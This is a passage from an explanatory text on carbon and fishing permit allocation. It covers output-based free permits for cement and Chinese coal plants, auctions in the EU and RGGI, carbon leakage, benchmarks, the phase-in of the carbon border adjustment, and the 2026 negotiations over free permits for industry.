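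These figures depend on an estimate of how much plants would otherwise have produced, and on the assumption that the allocation rule did not affect cement prices or consumption. In interviews cited by Branger and colleagues, cement executives said they had not passed on the cost of permits, partly because they feared losing free permits later. They also confirmed they had moved production around to reach the thresholds. They might have behaved differently at a higher permit price, but the reward for reaching a threshold would also have been larger.

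### Chinese coal plants

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, links permits to output without thresholds. According to the IEA's *China's Emissions Trading Scheme*, an International Energy Agency report from before the launch, a power plant's permits depend on how much electricity it generates, with a separate benchmark for each fuel and technology. Because the final count uses the same year's output, the plant doesn't have to wait for its reward, and the total number of permits grows when plants generate more. For each MWh, a plant pays

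permit cost = p × (its emission rate − benchmark)

Suppose permits cost €10 per tonne and the benchmark is 0.85 tonnes per MWh. A plant that emits 0.95 tonnes per MWh pays €1 for each MWh it generates, while one that emits 0.80 earns €0.50. If the number of free permits were fixed, generating another MWh would cost them €9.50 and €8 respectively. Under the Chinese rule, the cleaner plant therefore earns permit revenue by burning more coal. *Carbon Markets in China* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the benchmark as determining whether a firm receives a subsidy or a penalty.

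Zhang and Almond (2026), in *Too Little too Late?*, looked for this effect at 413 coal plants that operated from 2019 through 2023. As Nordqvist (2026) describes in *China's carbon market may reward cleaner plants while increasing output*, they used machine learning to estimate each plant's generation and emissions from satellite data, split the plants into two groups by the efficiency of their existing technology, and compared the groups before and after the market opened. Generation and emissions at the more efficient plants rose by about 5% relative to the others. Emissions per MWh did not clearly fall faster in either group, though those estimates were imprecise. Air quality downwind of the more efficient plants worsened relative to air quality downwind of the others.

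A relative rise of 5% does not show that China's total emissions went up. If efficient plants had only taken business from inefficient ones, the total would have fallen. Zhang and Almond also compared Chinese plants with coal plants in Indonesia and the Philippines, which suggested that emissions at the efficient Chinese plants had risen. They treat that comparison as weaker evidence because it uses only two countries with different pandemic policies and a short period before 2021. China's 2021 power shortage and its recovery from the pandemic also make the market's effect hard to isolate.

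The regional pilot markets that came before the national one had a different result. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *When carbon emission trading meets a regulated industry*, found that coal plants in the pilots burned less coal because they generated less electricity, not because they became more efficient.

Zhang and Almond argue that China needs tighter benchmarks or a different design if it wants to reduce total emissions. In its September 2026 plan, the government adjusted the power benchmarks but kept permits free and tied to emissions per unit of output for power, steel, cement and aluminium. The plan also prepares for a later mix of free and paid permits, according to a Chinese news report, *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (Liu, 2026).

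### Fishing before the quotas arrive

Fisheries offer evidence of what firms do before a cap begins. Governments often divide a limited catch into tradable quotas and give them to boats based on past catch, so boat owners benefit from having caught more.

The American surf clam fishery stopped issuing new licences in 1979, but owners could leave licensed boats idle. From 1985 to 1989, while officials and the industry negotiated a quota system, idle boats returned to fishing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a median of 138 active boats in those years, compared with 119 from 1980 to 1984. Most of the returning boats were large. The institute attributes their return directly to the decision to give quotas to active boats, and notes that the extra boats put more pressure on the clams. The final formula, agreed in 1989, used each boat's catch history. Comparing the two periods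 cannot rule out other causes for the boats' return, such as a better market for clams.

A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee could not recall any fishery where owners had invested in bigger boats in the hope of a bigger quota, and thought it would be too risky (openparliament.ca). The two accounts are compatible, because sending out an existing boat costs little if the quota never comes, whereas buying a new one may lead to a large loss.

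### Why governments update anyway

Updating encourages production, which governments sometimes want. Suppose a tonne of clinker emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €20. For each tonne it makes, a European plant with a fixed number of free permits uses €16 worth of permits that it could have sold. It may make less, and builders may import cement from a country with no carbon price, which is called carbon leakage. If each tonne of clinker instead earns the plant 0.766 permits, the cost drops to €0.68 per tonne. Prices hardly rise, and the plant has little reason to cut production.

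But if prices hardly rise, builders have no new reason to use less cement or choose another material. Branger and colleagues note that economists generally prefer to auction all permits and put a matching carbon charge on imports. Several papers recommend output-linked permits only as the next best choice, where governments cannot agree on such a charge. Goulder, Long and colleagues (2019) estimate this trade-off in *China's Unconventional Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System*. In their main simulations, the Chinese design cost about 47% more overall than ordinary cap-and-trade, but electricity prices rose less and fewer emissions moved abroad.

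A government that updates permit allocations to protect industry also has to choose whether to base them on output or emissions. Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances*, found that using output costs distinctly less when firms cannot influence the permit price. Both measures subsidise production, but basing permits on emissions also makes it cheaper to pollute. The country then buys foreign permits when it could have cut its own emissions and sold permits instead.

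### Choosing a baseline

A regulator can prevent a race for permits by choosing a baseline that ended before firms heard of it. American fisheries regulators do this with a control date. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* explains that the council may recommend ignoring activity after that date when it decides who qualifies for a new scheme. On 21 March 2013, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) published a notice with a control date of 1 March, 20 days earlier, for trawlers in the Gulf of Alaska. NMFS (2013) stated that the aim was to discourage speculative entry while officials considered whether to allocate fishing privileges.

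A control date works only if people believe it will hold. In a notice for charter boats in Hawaii, NMFS said that the regional council could choose a different date or none. An owner who expects the date to move may still gain by fishing harder, and as more owners do so, more will press for a later date. Secrecy also fails if firms can guess that a cap is coming before the regulator announces it. The older a baseline gets, the less it matches what firms now do, which was the problem with giving Spanish cement plants permits based on the boom years.

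If firms foresee the baseline, averaging several years weakens their incentive to raise emissions. With a five-year allocation, an extra tonne earns five permits under a one-year baseline but only one under a five-year average. A firm can still raise its emissions in all five years, but it then pays for five years of extra production to get the permits that one year would earn under a one-year baseline. A median is harder to raise, since one unusually busy year barely changes it. Letting each firm pick its busiest year, as the Los Angeles scheme did, makes the baseline easier to raise, because one exceptional year is enough.

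All of these rules depend on accurate figures. A firm that can overstate its past use gains permits without the expense of producing anything, so regulators need records that someone else can check. The Pacific Fishery Management Council warned boat owners in 2006 that they might have to keep documents proving their past catches. A scheme like China's needs reliable figures for output and emissions every year. According to Dialogue Earth, serious doubts arose about some participants' emissions data in late June 2021, as officials prepared to open the market.

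## Why did power companies lose their free permits?

From 2013 most European power companies had to buy permits instead of getting them free from governments. In all the emissions schemes described so far, governments started by giving permits away, mainly to win the consent of firms that could block a cap. European power companies were the first to lose their free permits, because it was clear from their prices that they could pass the cost on to customers.

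### Free permits as the price of consent

The permits in the American sulphur programme were expected to be worth $5 billion a year. That was about $20 for each American, but about $1.3 million for each of the 3,842 existing and planned generating units in the EPA's records. Utilities therefore had good reason to hire lobbyists, while few customers would have noticed their share.

Firms also feared that a cap would cost more than governments predicted, and free permits reduce that risk. In the example of firms A and B, B pays €1,800 if it starts with 60 free permits and €5,400 if it has to buy all the permits it needs. If cutting emissions turned out to be twice as expensive as expected, the permit price would double, and B would pay an extra €1,800 with the free permits or €5,400 without them.

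A few politicians blocked acid rain bills in Congress throughout the 1980s, as Joskow and Schmalensee describe. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee that handled the bills, feared that any change to the Clean Air Act would bring stricter limits on car emissions. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, came from West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal. Some bills included a national electricity tax to help the Midwest pay for its emissions cuts, but western and north-eastern states opposed the tax. The deadlock ended after the 1988 elections, when George H. W. Bush became president and a supporter of acid rain controls replaced Byrd as leader.

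Congress could use permits to compensate the losers without a new tax. Byrd proposed generous payments to coal miners who lost their jobs, but the Senate rejected the proposal by one vote. Congress did, however, set aside 3.5 million permits to encourage utilities to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke so that a plant can keep burning high-sulphur coal. Other provisions were very narrow. One covered small units belonging to utilities of a certain size with fewer than 78,000 customers, and only the city of Springfield, Missouri, qualified. Another helped five units in North Dakota, the home state of the chairman of the Senate's environment committee.

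These favours hardly weakened the cap, because the negotiators had added a clause, known as the ratchet, that scaled down almost all second-phase allocations to fit a fixed total. When the EPA calculated the allocations in 1992, the ratchet removed about 9.6% of the permits that the other rules would have granted. Most of the negotiators had expected less than 5%. A utility that won extra permits therefore took them mostly from other utilities. The main exception was the extra 200,000 permits a year for the Midwest in the first phase.

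Joskow and Schmalensee also tested whether legislators' power explained the second-phase allocation. Most committee and leadership posts did not predict which states gained, but large states with close elections tended to do well. When Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes in both houses, the actual allocation beat the plausible alternatives. They concluded that the result looked more like a bargain acceptable to a majority than a victory for a narrow interest. Schmalensee had helped prepare the Bush administration's proposals and Joskow had advised the EPA on carrying out the law, so neither was a detached observer.

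### How Europe came to give permits away

The European Commission originally wanted a tax on carbon and energy, which it proposed in 1991. Taxes needed every government's agreement, and Britain was among those that blocked this one. Emissions trading needed only a qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single country has a veto. It was also easier to persuade industry to accept trading, according to *The Origin, Evolution and Consequences of the EU Emissions Trading System* (Skjærseth and Wettestad, 2009). Commission officials told companies that trading would keep costs down and that firms with shrinking emissions could make money by selling permits.

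Only five of the 15 member states supported the idea at first, and in 2000 roughly as many votes were against it as for it. In March 2001 the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. European governments wanted to save the treaty, and they used emissions trading to show that they meant to comply with it. The Commission preferred to set the cap centrally, but most governments wanted to allocate permits themselves, and its October 2001 proposal let them. The European Parliament tried to change both the national control and the allocation method, with little success.

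Some economists thought that free permits might even produce a stricter cap. Brandt and Svendsen (2003), in *The Political Economy of Climate Change Policy in the EU*, modelled the influence of industry, consumers and environmentalists, and found that giving permits away could create stronger pressure for an ambitious target than a tax or an auction. Lai (2008), in *Auctions or grandfathering*, noted that most environmental groups supported free permits, while some polluting industries preferred auctions. If industry fights a cap less when its permits are free, an environmental group may reasonably accept free permits in return for a lower cap.

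Europe did not get that result in its first trading period. Congress fixed the total before utilities argued over their shares, whereas each European government set its own total while its companies were asking for more permits. Skjærseth and Wettestad report that governments hesitated to be the first to publish a plan because they feared that others would then treat their own industries more generously. The Commission cut about 290 million permits from the first plans, less than 4.5% of the total.

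### The 2009 reform

By the second round, the Commission had verified emissions data for 2005. The first 17 plans it received proposed caps about 15% above that year's emissions. The Commission made most countries lower their caps, and the average cap for all 27 countries ended up about 6.5% below the 2005 level. In January 2008, it proposed abolishing the national plans.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/29/EC* (2009) replaced national caps with a single European cap that shrank every year. Auctioning became the default way to allocate permits, and from 2013 electricity producers could no longer receive free permits for the power they generated, with a few exceptions. Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, called the shift in who held the permits' value the most important change of the new trading period.

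The directive's preamble calls auctioning the simplest method and says it should eliminate windfall profits and treat newcomers fairly. Auctioning does not eliminate all windfalls, however, because nuclear plants still gain from the higher electricity price.

*Fixing the EU Emissions Trading System* gives two main reasons for the reform. Governments changed their positions after bad experience with the scheme, and the EU negotiated the reform as part of a larger package on energy and climate, which made agreement easier. Common rules also removed a risk for governments that wanted to sell permits. Under national plans, a country that held auctions would have taken money from its own power companies while their foreign competitors kept theirs.

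Governments stood to gain a great deal of money as well, though there is little direct evidence of how hard finance ministries pushed for it. The terms suited them because each government could decide how to use its revenue. The directive said only that at least half should go to climate and energy purposes, and governments could count other policies of equal value towards that half.

Power companies lost their free permits while most factories kept many of theirs because power companies faced less foreign competition. The reasons above don't explain the difference, since national plans had covered both groups and an auction would have raised money from both. A builder can import cement by ship, but electricity from outside the EU has to come through a limited number of power lines. The directive justifies full auctioning for the power sector by its ability to pass on the cost of carbon.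 The windfalls also weakened the companies' case for free permits. The companies had defended their prices by arguing that any sensible firm charges for the value of its permits, and a firm that can do so has a weak claim to compensation. Factories that used a lot of electricity had been paying the higher prices too, and they were better organised than households in opposing the companies.

Firms had lost their grandfathered permits, but past emissions still determined how governments shared most of the auction revenue. The directive divided 88% of the permits for auction among member states in proportion to their emissions in 2005 or their average for 2005 to 2007, whichever was higher. Another 10% went to certain countries, mainly poorer ones, and 2% to countries whose emissions in 2005 were at least 20% below their Kyoto base-year level.

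### The exception for lower-income states

Article 10c of the directive made an exception that let eight countries, including Poland, keep giving free permits to their power stations. A country qualified if it had little or no connection to the main European grid in 2007. It also qualified if it produced more than 30% of its electricity from a single fossil fuel in 2006 and had a GDP per head of no more than half the EU average. Only plants that were running, or on which work had physically begun, by the end of 2008 were eligible.

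In 2013 the free permits could cover at most 70% of the country's average emissions from 2005 to 2007 from supplying its own customers, and that share had to fall to zero by 2020. Suppose those emissions were 100 million tonnes a year. The country could give away 70 million permits in 2013 and, if the number fell in equal steps, 280 million in all, worth €2.8 billion at €10 each. The EU subtracted these permits from the number the country could auction, so its own treasury bore the cost, not other countries.

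In return, the government had to submit a national plan for investment in cleaner technology, better infrastructure and a wider mix of energy sources. The investments had to match the market value of the free permits as far as possible, and companies had to report on them every year. The Commission could reject all or part of an application.

It is doubtful how much extra investment this produced, because companies could count projects from 25 June 2009 onwards, more than three years before they received the first of these permits. Carbon Market Watch (2016), an environmental group, called for a guarantee that the permits would not pay for projects that companies would have carried out anyway. It also wanted renewable energy firms outside the scheme to be able to compete for the money.

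The exception continued past its original end date. An amended version of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) allows it for countries whose GDP per head in 2013 was below 60% of the EU average.

### The American states that started with auctions

Ten north-eastern states, including New York and Massachusetts, skipped the free stage almost entirely. Their Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide from power stations since 2009. In December 2005 the participating states agreed to auction at least 25% of the permits. By the time the scheme began, they planned to auction 91% on average, according to *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in the Northeastern United States* (2008) by the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators.

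The states sell permits every three months. Bidders submit sealed offers, and the states accept them from the highest price down until the permits run out. All winners pay the price of the lowest accepted offer. If 100 permits are for sale and five firms each bid for 22, at $7, $6, $5, $4 and $3, the fifth firm gets 12 and everyone pays $3. No buyer may take more than a quarter of the permits in one auction, which makes it harder to corner the market. A minimum price, originally $1.86, limits how far large buyers can push the price down.

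The states could do this partly because of how they regulated electricity. When Congress gave away sulphur permits, regulators still set most utilities' prices according to their costs. Almost all the RGGI states had since moved to competitive wholesale markets, where free permits would bring generators windfalls, as they had in Europe. A study prepared for RGGI estimated these at $1 billion a year or more if all permits were free. In a white paper addressed to RGGI (2005), stakeholders argued that even without free permits, most generators would gain more from higher electricity prices than they would lose in costs. The move had also broken up many utilities, and the owner of a nuclear plant, or a company that only delivered electricity, had little reason to fight an auction.

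RGGI's supporters also argued that power companies did not need the money from free permits. Under the sulphur programme, a utility could sell free permits to pay for a scrubber, but no comparable equipment existed for carbon dioxide. The states therefore wanted to spend the money on helping customers use less electricity. This argument was stronger politically than economically, because a power company can cut carbon dioxide by burning gas instead of coal, and in a well-functioning permit market it has the same reason to do so whether or not its permits are free.

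The RGGI states had a harder task than Europe in one respect, because their power stations competed with plants in neighbouring states that had no carbon cap. The states knew this and went ahead. A fixed number of free permits would not have solved the problem, because it would not have lowered the cost of generating more electricity.

In *Reclaiming the Atmospheric Commons*, Raymond puts more weight on ideas. He attributes the change to "normative reframing", which means getting people to judge an old question by a different moral standard. Raymond argues that auctions succeeded once people thought polluters should buy permits from the public and the public should share the benefits. This fits how the states promoted the scheme, but those states also had competitive markets and could learn from Europe's experience, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the reframing alone.

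The auctions were also cheap for power companies at first. Emissions turned out to be well below the cap, so the permit price worked like a small carbon tax, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The Regulatory Assistance Project had reported estimates of up to $1 billion a year in revenue, but by June 2017 the states had raised $2.7 billion, according to Resources for the Future (2017), or about $300 million a year. Europe's 2009 decision came after RGGI's, but the directive's reasons all come from Europe's own experience, so the timing does not show that the EU copied the American states.

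### Where the auction money goes

EU permit auctions raised over €258 billion from 2013 to 2025, including more than €43 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission. Revenue depends heavily on the permit price. The European Environment Agency reports that member states' income from the auctions rose from €5 billion in 2017 to €33 billion in 2023, then fell to €24 billion in 2024. More permits were sold in 2024, but the average price dropped from about €84 to €65 and a larger share went to European funds. Of the €38.8 billion raised that year, €6.3 billion went to the Modernisation Fund and €2.4 billion to the Innovation Fund, which supports new clean technology.

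Member states reported that about 75% of their auction revenue from 2013 to 2022 went to climate and energy purposes, above the 50% target. Since June 2023 they have had to use all of it that way, except for money that compensates heavy electricity users for higher power prices. The auctions may add less climate and energy spending than these figures suggest, because governments can count spending of equal value that they would have done anyway. To the extent that the rule changes how governments spend, it prevents them from using the revenue to cut taxes on work, an option economists saw as a major advantage of auctions.

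Spending auction revenue on visible projects creates groups that want the auctions to continue, such as rail builders, households with newly insulated homes and governments that rely on the income. To build public support, the Commission asks member states to put up plaques and labels naming the EU ETS as the source of funds. The effect of the plaques on public opinion is unknown.

The RGGI states made a similar promise to electricity customers from the start. They planned to spend 74% of the revenue on saving energy, with shares ranging from 39% in Delaware and Maryland to 99% in Vermont. IETA (2025), a business association that promotes emissions trading, credits RGGI with over $20 billion in savings on energy bills. Inside Investigator reports that Connecticut has received $627 million since 2009 and has used $117 million since 2022 to cut electricity rates directly.

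Support is harder to keep when permits become expensive. In *With Tax Now $35 Per Ton, Are RGGI Rebates on the Way?*, a critical commentary from Virginia, Haner (2026) notes that the auction price reached $35 a ton in June 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. At that price Virginia could collect $800 million or more a year, which Haner calls a tax. In a competitive market, free permits would raise electricity prices about as much as auctioned ones and leave the state no revenue to return to customers. But an auction makes the government's share visible, so it is easier for opponents to attack.

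### Is free allocation only a temporary stage?

European power companies are the best evidence that free permits can lead to auctions. The first two trading periods gave the Commission reliable emissions data and showed how free permits affected electricity prices. The original directive set minimum free shares only up to 2012, so the companies had no promise of free permits after that. Airlines are also moving to auctions. They used to receive most of their permits free, with about 15% auctioned, but from 2026 most aviation permits are auctioned, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

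Free allocation has lasted much longer elsewhere. American utilities still receive free sulphur permits more than 30 years after Congress passed the law. Under the 2009 directive, free allocation to European factories outside the sectors most exposed to foreign competition was to fall from 80% of the benchmark amount in 2013 to 30% in 2020 and none in 2027. In 2018 the European Union still described full auctioning as the goal, but said the risk of carbon leakage justified postponing it. Heavy industry has kept many of its free permits since then.

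Power companies therefore lost their free permits when governments could show that the companies did not need them, and when governments had another use for the money from selling them. A scheme's age alone does not end free permits. RGGI's founders met both conditions before their scheme began, partly because Europe had already tried giving power companies free permits.

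## Why does heavy industry still receive free permits?

European power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013, but makers of steel, cement, chemicals, glass and paper still get most of theirs free. The official reason is carbon leakage, the risk that production would move to countries without a carbon price. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) values the free permits handed out since 2013 at €255 billion, almost as much as the auctions have raised. For some industries, the EU has begun to replace free permits with a charge on imports. The switch was due to finish in 2034, but the EU is now negotiating a delay.

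### The leakage argument

Suppose a European plant can make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, for €50 a tonne before it pays for carbon. Imported clinker costs €75. The European plant emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, so at €80 a permit its full cost is €114. Cement makers will not pay that when they can import for €75. The plant closes, and a foreign plant makes the clinker instead. Other European firms can use the permits it no longer needs, so global emissions rise.

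Free permits let a cement plant compete with imports if the number it receives depends on its output. A plant that receives 0.656 free permits for each tonne of clinker it makes pays only about €11.50 per tonne of clinker for its carbon emissions.

The argument depends on foreign competition stopping the plant from raising its price. A firm that can't raise its price may need free permits to survive, but one that can add their value to its prices doesn't need them and earns a windfall profit, as the power companies did. Most of the dispute over industry's free permits is about how many factories can raise their prices in this way.

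### The EU formula

Since 2013 the EU has used one formula for factories in all member states:

free permits = benchmark × activity level × leakage factor × correction factor

The benchmark is a number of permits per tonne of product, derived from the emissions of the most efficient 10% of European plants. There are 52 product benchmarks. Factories whose products have no benchmark get permits based on the heat or fuel they use, under two "fallback" benchmarks.

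The activity level is the factory's output in a past period. Since 2021, governments have adjusted this level when a factory's average output over two years changes by 15% (López Hernández, 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*). A factory whose output drops by 10% therefore still receives permits for goods it no longer makes.

The leakage factor is 100% for industries on an official list, which the Commission draws up based on how much each industry emits and trades. The list includes steel, cement and concentrated tomato purée. For most other industries the factor is 30%, falling to zero by 2030.

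The correction factor limits the total number of free permits. EU law reserves 57% of all permits for auction. If the allocations calculated from the other three terms add up to more than the remainder, the Commission reduces free permits by the same percentage for every factory, though it now exempts the most efficient 10%. According to López Hernández, the factor fell from 94.27% in 2013 to 78.01% in 2020, and was 100% from 2021 to 2025.

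Take a cement plant that makes 1 million tonnes of clinker a year and emits 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2020 the benchmark was 0.766 permits per tonne of clinker, so the plant got

0.766 × 1,000,000 × 100% × 78.01% = about 598,000 free permits

The benchmark for 2026 to 2030 is 0.656. If no correction applies, the formula gives the plant 656,000 permits before a deduction linked to the import charge. That is more than it got in 2020, even though the benchmark is stricter.

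### How the benchmarks change

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the new benchmarks. For clinker, the most efficient plants averaged 0.689 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne in 2021 and 2022, 10% below the original benchmark of 0.766, which was based on 2007 and 2008. The Commission divided this fall by 14 years to get an annual rate of 0.72%, then assumed the same rate for 20 years. The resulting 14.4% reduction lowers the benchmark from 0.766 to 0.656.

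The total reduction over the 20 years must lie between 6% and 50%. These limits matter a great deal for some products:

| Product | Emissions of the most efficient 10%, tonnes per tonne | Free permits per tonne | Permits as a share of those emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot metal (molten iron for steel) | 1.360 | 1.248 | 92% |
| Grey cement clinker | 0.689 | 0.656 | 95% |
| Newsprint | 0.018 | 0.149 | 828% |

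Blast furnaces have hardly improved, so the benchmark for hot metal fell by the minimum of 6%, and even the best furnaces must buy some permits. The best newsprint mills have almost stopped emitting, but their benchmark could fall by at most half. Such a mill gets about eight free permits for each one it needs and can sell the rest.

A benchmark can also discourage a new technology if its definition is too narrow. Steelmakers can produce iron by direct reduction, which uses natural gas or hydrogen instead of coke. The hot metal benchmark originally did not cover this process, so a steelmaker that switched could not claim the benchmark's permits. The Commission widened the definition in 2024. A steelmaker that makes iron with emissions of 0.25 tonnes per tonne still gets permits based on the benchmark of 1.248, and can sell about one permit per tonne of iron. The Commission leaves direct reduction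 plants out of the average for the best 10% in this period, so that the first firms to switch do not shrink everyone's allocation, including their own.

### How much did the risk of relocation justify?

The leakage list treats all factories in an industry alike, although some could move abroad far more easily than others. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, found that to prevent as much relocation as possible, a government should give each additional free permit to the firm where it would most reduce the expected damage.

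Suppose two factories each employ 500 people. Another €1 million of free permits would reduce the first factory's chance of leaving by 4 percentage points and the second's by 1 point. The extra permits would therefore save an average of 20 jobs at the first factory and 5 at the second. Moving €1 million of permits from the second to the first would save a net 15 jobs on average, at no extra cost to the public.

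Martin and colleagues interviewed managers in six European countries about how a carbon price would affect their decisions to close or move production. They found that the EU rules substantially overcompensated firms for the risk that they would leave. Dividing the same total compensation efficiently would have cut the risk of job losses by more than half. In a companion paper the same year, *On the empirical content of carbon leakage criteria in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, they found that the risk managers reported was related to how much carbon their industry emits, but not to how much it trades. Yet most protected industries had qualified because of their trade. Better criteria could have raised up to €3 billion a year in extra auction revenue without increasing leakage.

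Managers have a reason to exaggerate when they tell researchers that a policy might drive their firms abroad. If they did exaggerate, the overcompensation was even larger than estimated. A bigger limitation is that the interviews took place when permits were much cheaper than they are now, and a firm that would have stayed at €15 a permit might leave at €80.

Studies of firms' actual behavior have the same limitation. Bruegel cites research that found modest effects of the EU scheme on profits and employment, including a study of French manufacturers that cut their emissions substantially without becoming less competitive. But those firms had free permits for much of their emissions, so the absence of leakage could mean either that the risk was small or that the free permits prevented it.

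### Industrial windfalls

*Additional Profits of Sectors and Firms from the EU ETS* (De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021), a study by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates how much industry gained from the scheme. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free permits, commissioned it. According to Bruegel, the study put the gain at €26 billion to €46 billion for 15 industries from 2008 to 2019, or roughly €2 billion to €4 billion a year. Iron and steel producers and refineries gained most.

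The money came from surplus permits, cheap foreign credits and higher prices. Suppose the cement plant received 800,000 free permits in a recession year but emitted only 700,000 tonnes. Selling the surplus at €10 a permit earned it €1 million. The EU also let firms meet part of their obligation with credits from emission cuts in other countries, which were often cheaper than permits. If the plant bought 50,000 credits at €4, used them in place of permits and sold those permits at €10, it made another €300,000. Finally, if it made 875,000 tonnes of clinker and charged €4 a tonne more because permits had a market price, it earned €3.5 million from customers for permits it had received for free.

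Researchers can calculate the first two amounts from public records of permits, credits and prices. The third is the least certain part of the windfall because they have to estimate what clinker would have cost without the carbon market. Industry disputes this estimate, and firms that compete with imports argue that they cannot raise their prices.

Bruegel's own analysis from January 2026 avoids the problem by comparing permits with emissions. Between 2005 and 2024, producers of metals, minerals, chemicals and paper often received more free permits than they used. This shows that many factories faced no net carbon bill, but like the 2005 surplus, it does not by itself prove over-allocation.

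Bruegel also reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% from 2013 to 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector. It blames generous free permits, but they are probably only part of the explanation. Power companies could switch from coal to gas, wind and solar, often with subsidies, while cement plants release carbon dioxide from limestone whatever fuel they burn. In its own evaluation, the Commission mentions both the extra support for clean electricity and the power sector's lack of free permits. It concludes that free permits in steel, cement and chemicals have "not been conducive to driving transformational change".

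### A charge on imports

The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) tackles leakage by making importers pay for carbon too. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen, and its charges began in 2026. If a foreign plant emits 0.9 tonnes for each tonne of clinker and the permit price is €80, an importer will pay €72 per tonne of clinker once the system is complete, less any carbon price already paid abroad. The European plant will pay €64. Producing where carbon is free will then give neither plant an advantage, and the cleaner plant will pay less.

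If European factories kept their free permits as well, they would have protection twice over. The EU therefore multiplies their free permits by a CBAM factor that falls each year, and phases in the charge on importers to match. For the cement plant, assuming that its output and emissions do not change and permits stay at €80, current law gives these results:

| Year | CBAM factor | Free permits | Permits to buy | Cost |
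|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 639,600 | 160,400 | €13 million |
| 2028 | 90% | 590,400 | 209,600 | €17 million |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 508,400 | 291,600 | €23 million |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 337,840 | 462,160 | €37 million |
| 2034 | 0% | 0 | 800,000 | €64 million |

The steepest fall comes between 2029 and 2030, which helps explain why industry wants to change the schedule before then.

The import charge does nothing for exports. A European plant that sells clinker in Africa will pay €64 a tonne for carbon from 2034, while its competitors there may pay nothing. The charge also does not cover refineries, glass, ceramics, paper or most chemicals. These industries keep their free permits, and current law sets no date for ending them.

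### The dispute over 2026 to 2030

The new benchmarks caused the first dispute of 2026. Member states approved them in June by 17 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. López Hernández reports that the benchmarks would reduce free permits by more than 16% on average compared with 2021. The heat and fuel benchmarks, which fell by 34% each, drew the most vocal opposition.

A kiln that burns natural gas emits 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of fuel. The new fuel benchmark gives it 28.1 permits per terajoule, enough for half of its emissions, while the old one covered about three quarters. The most efficient 10% of fuel users averaged 10.4 tonnes per terajoule, which a plant cannot reach by burning gas more efficiently, only by using a different source of energy. Spain's industry minister asked for separate benchmarks for different temperature ranges, because a single figure does not reflect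 what each process needs.

Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked the Commission to freeze the old benchmarks. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain wanted a separate law, backdated to January 2026, to correct the new benchmarks. The Commission proposed such a law in July, and on 22 October the European Parliament voted 474 to 82 for more free permits, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*.

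Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 12 November that provides about 121 million extra free permits for 2026 to 2030. Of these, some 88 million were already available under existing rules, 5 million are for highly exposed industries, and 28 million are permits that factories did not receive because they failed to meet conditions for free allocation (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). Since a reform in 2023, for example, a factory can lose 20% of its free permits if it ignores the recommendations of an energy audit. The deal returns these permits to industry as a whole, although each such factory still loses its own.

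EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026) puts the value of the extra permits at more than €10 billion. The deal also requires the Commission to set separate fuel benchmarks for individual industries, which should help ceramics makers in particular. The Parliament and the Council must still endorse it.

### The dispute over the years after 2030

The Commission's larger proposal, published on 17 July 2026, would delay the end of free permits from 2034 to 2038 for industries covered by the import charge. From 2028, it would restore 15% of the permits that the CBAM factor takes away. If the EU applied this evenly each year, the factor for 2030 would rise from 51.5% to about 58.8%. The cement plant would then get roughly 48,000 more free permits that year, worth €3.8 million. Under the proposal, exposed industries outside the import charge would continue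 to receive free permits until 2040.

In return, factories would have to invest. From 2031 a firm would get 80% of its free permits if it had an approved plan for cutting emissions within the EU. It would get the other 20% at the end of each five-year period, once verifiers had confirmed the investments and the cuts. A factory entitled to 500,000 permits over five years would receive 80,000 a year for its plan and the last 100,000, worth €8 million at €80 each, after verification. A firm that moved its production out of the EU would have to return permits it had received.

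*MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Parliament's Environment Committee adopted its negotiating position on 7 December by 54 votes to 31, with two abstentions. The committee accepted 2038 as the end date but wants a more gradual path to it. Under the other changes described in *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (EUbusiness, 2026), the most efficient companies would get 10% more free permits and the least efficient would get fewer. The committee would also use up to 114 million permits to protect exports to countries without a similar carbon price. It asked the Commission to consider by 2030 whether the scheme should cover data centres, though that would cap their emissions rather than their computing power.

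| | Current law | Commission proposal | Environment Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of free permits under the import charge | 2034 | 2038 | 2038, more gradually |
| Share of free permits given for a plan alone | no general rule | 80% | 95% in 2031, falling to 0% by 2040 |
| Annual cut in the cap after 2030 | 4.4% | 3.7%, then 1.7% from 2036 | 3.8%, falling in steps to 1.7% from 2039 |

The committee's conditions are weaker than the Commission's at first but much stricter later. Under both versions, as under the 10c rule for power stations, a firm could get permits for projects it would have carried out anyway. Granting permits for verified emission cuts instead of plans does not fully solve this, because some of those cuts would have happened without the permits.

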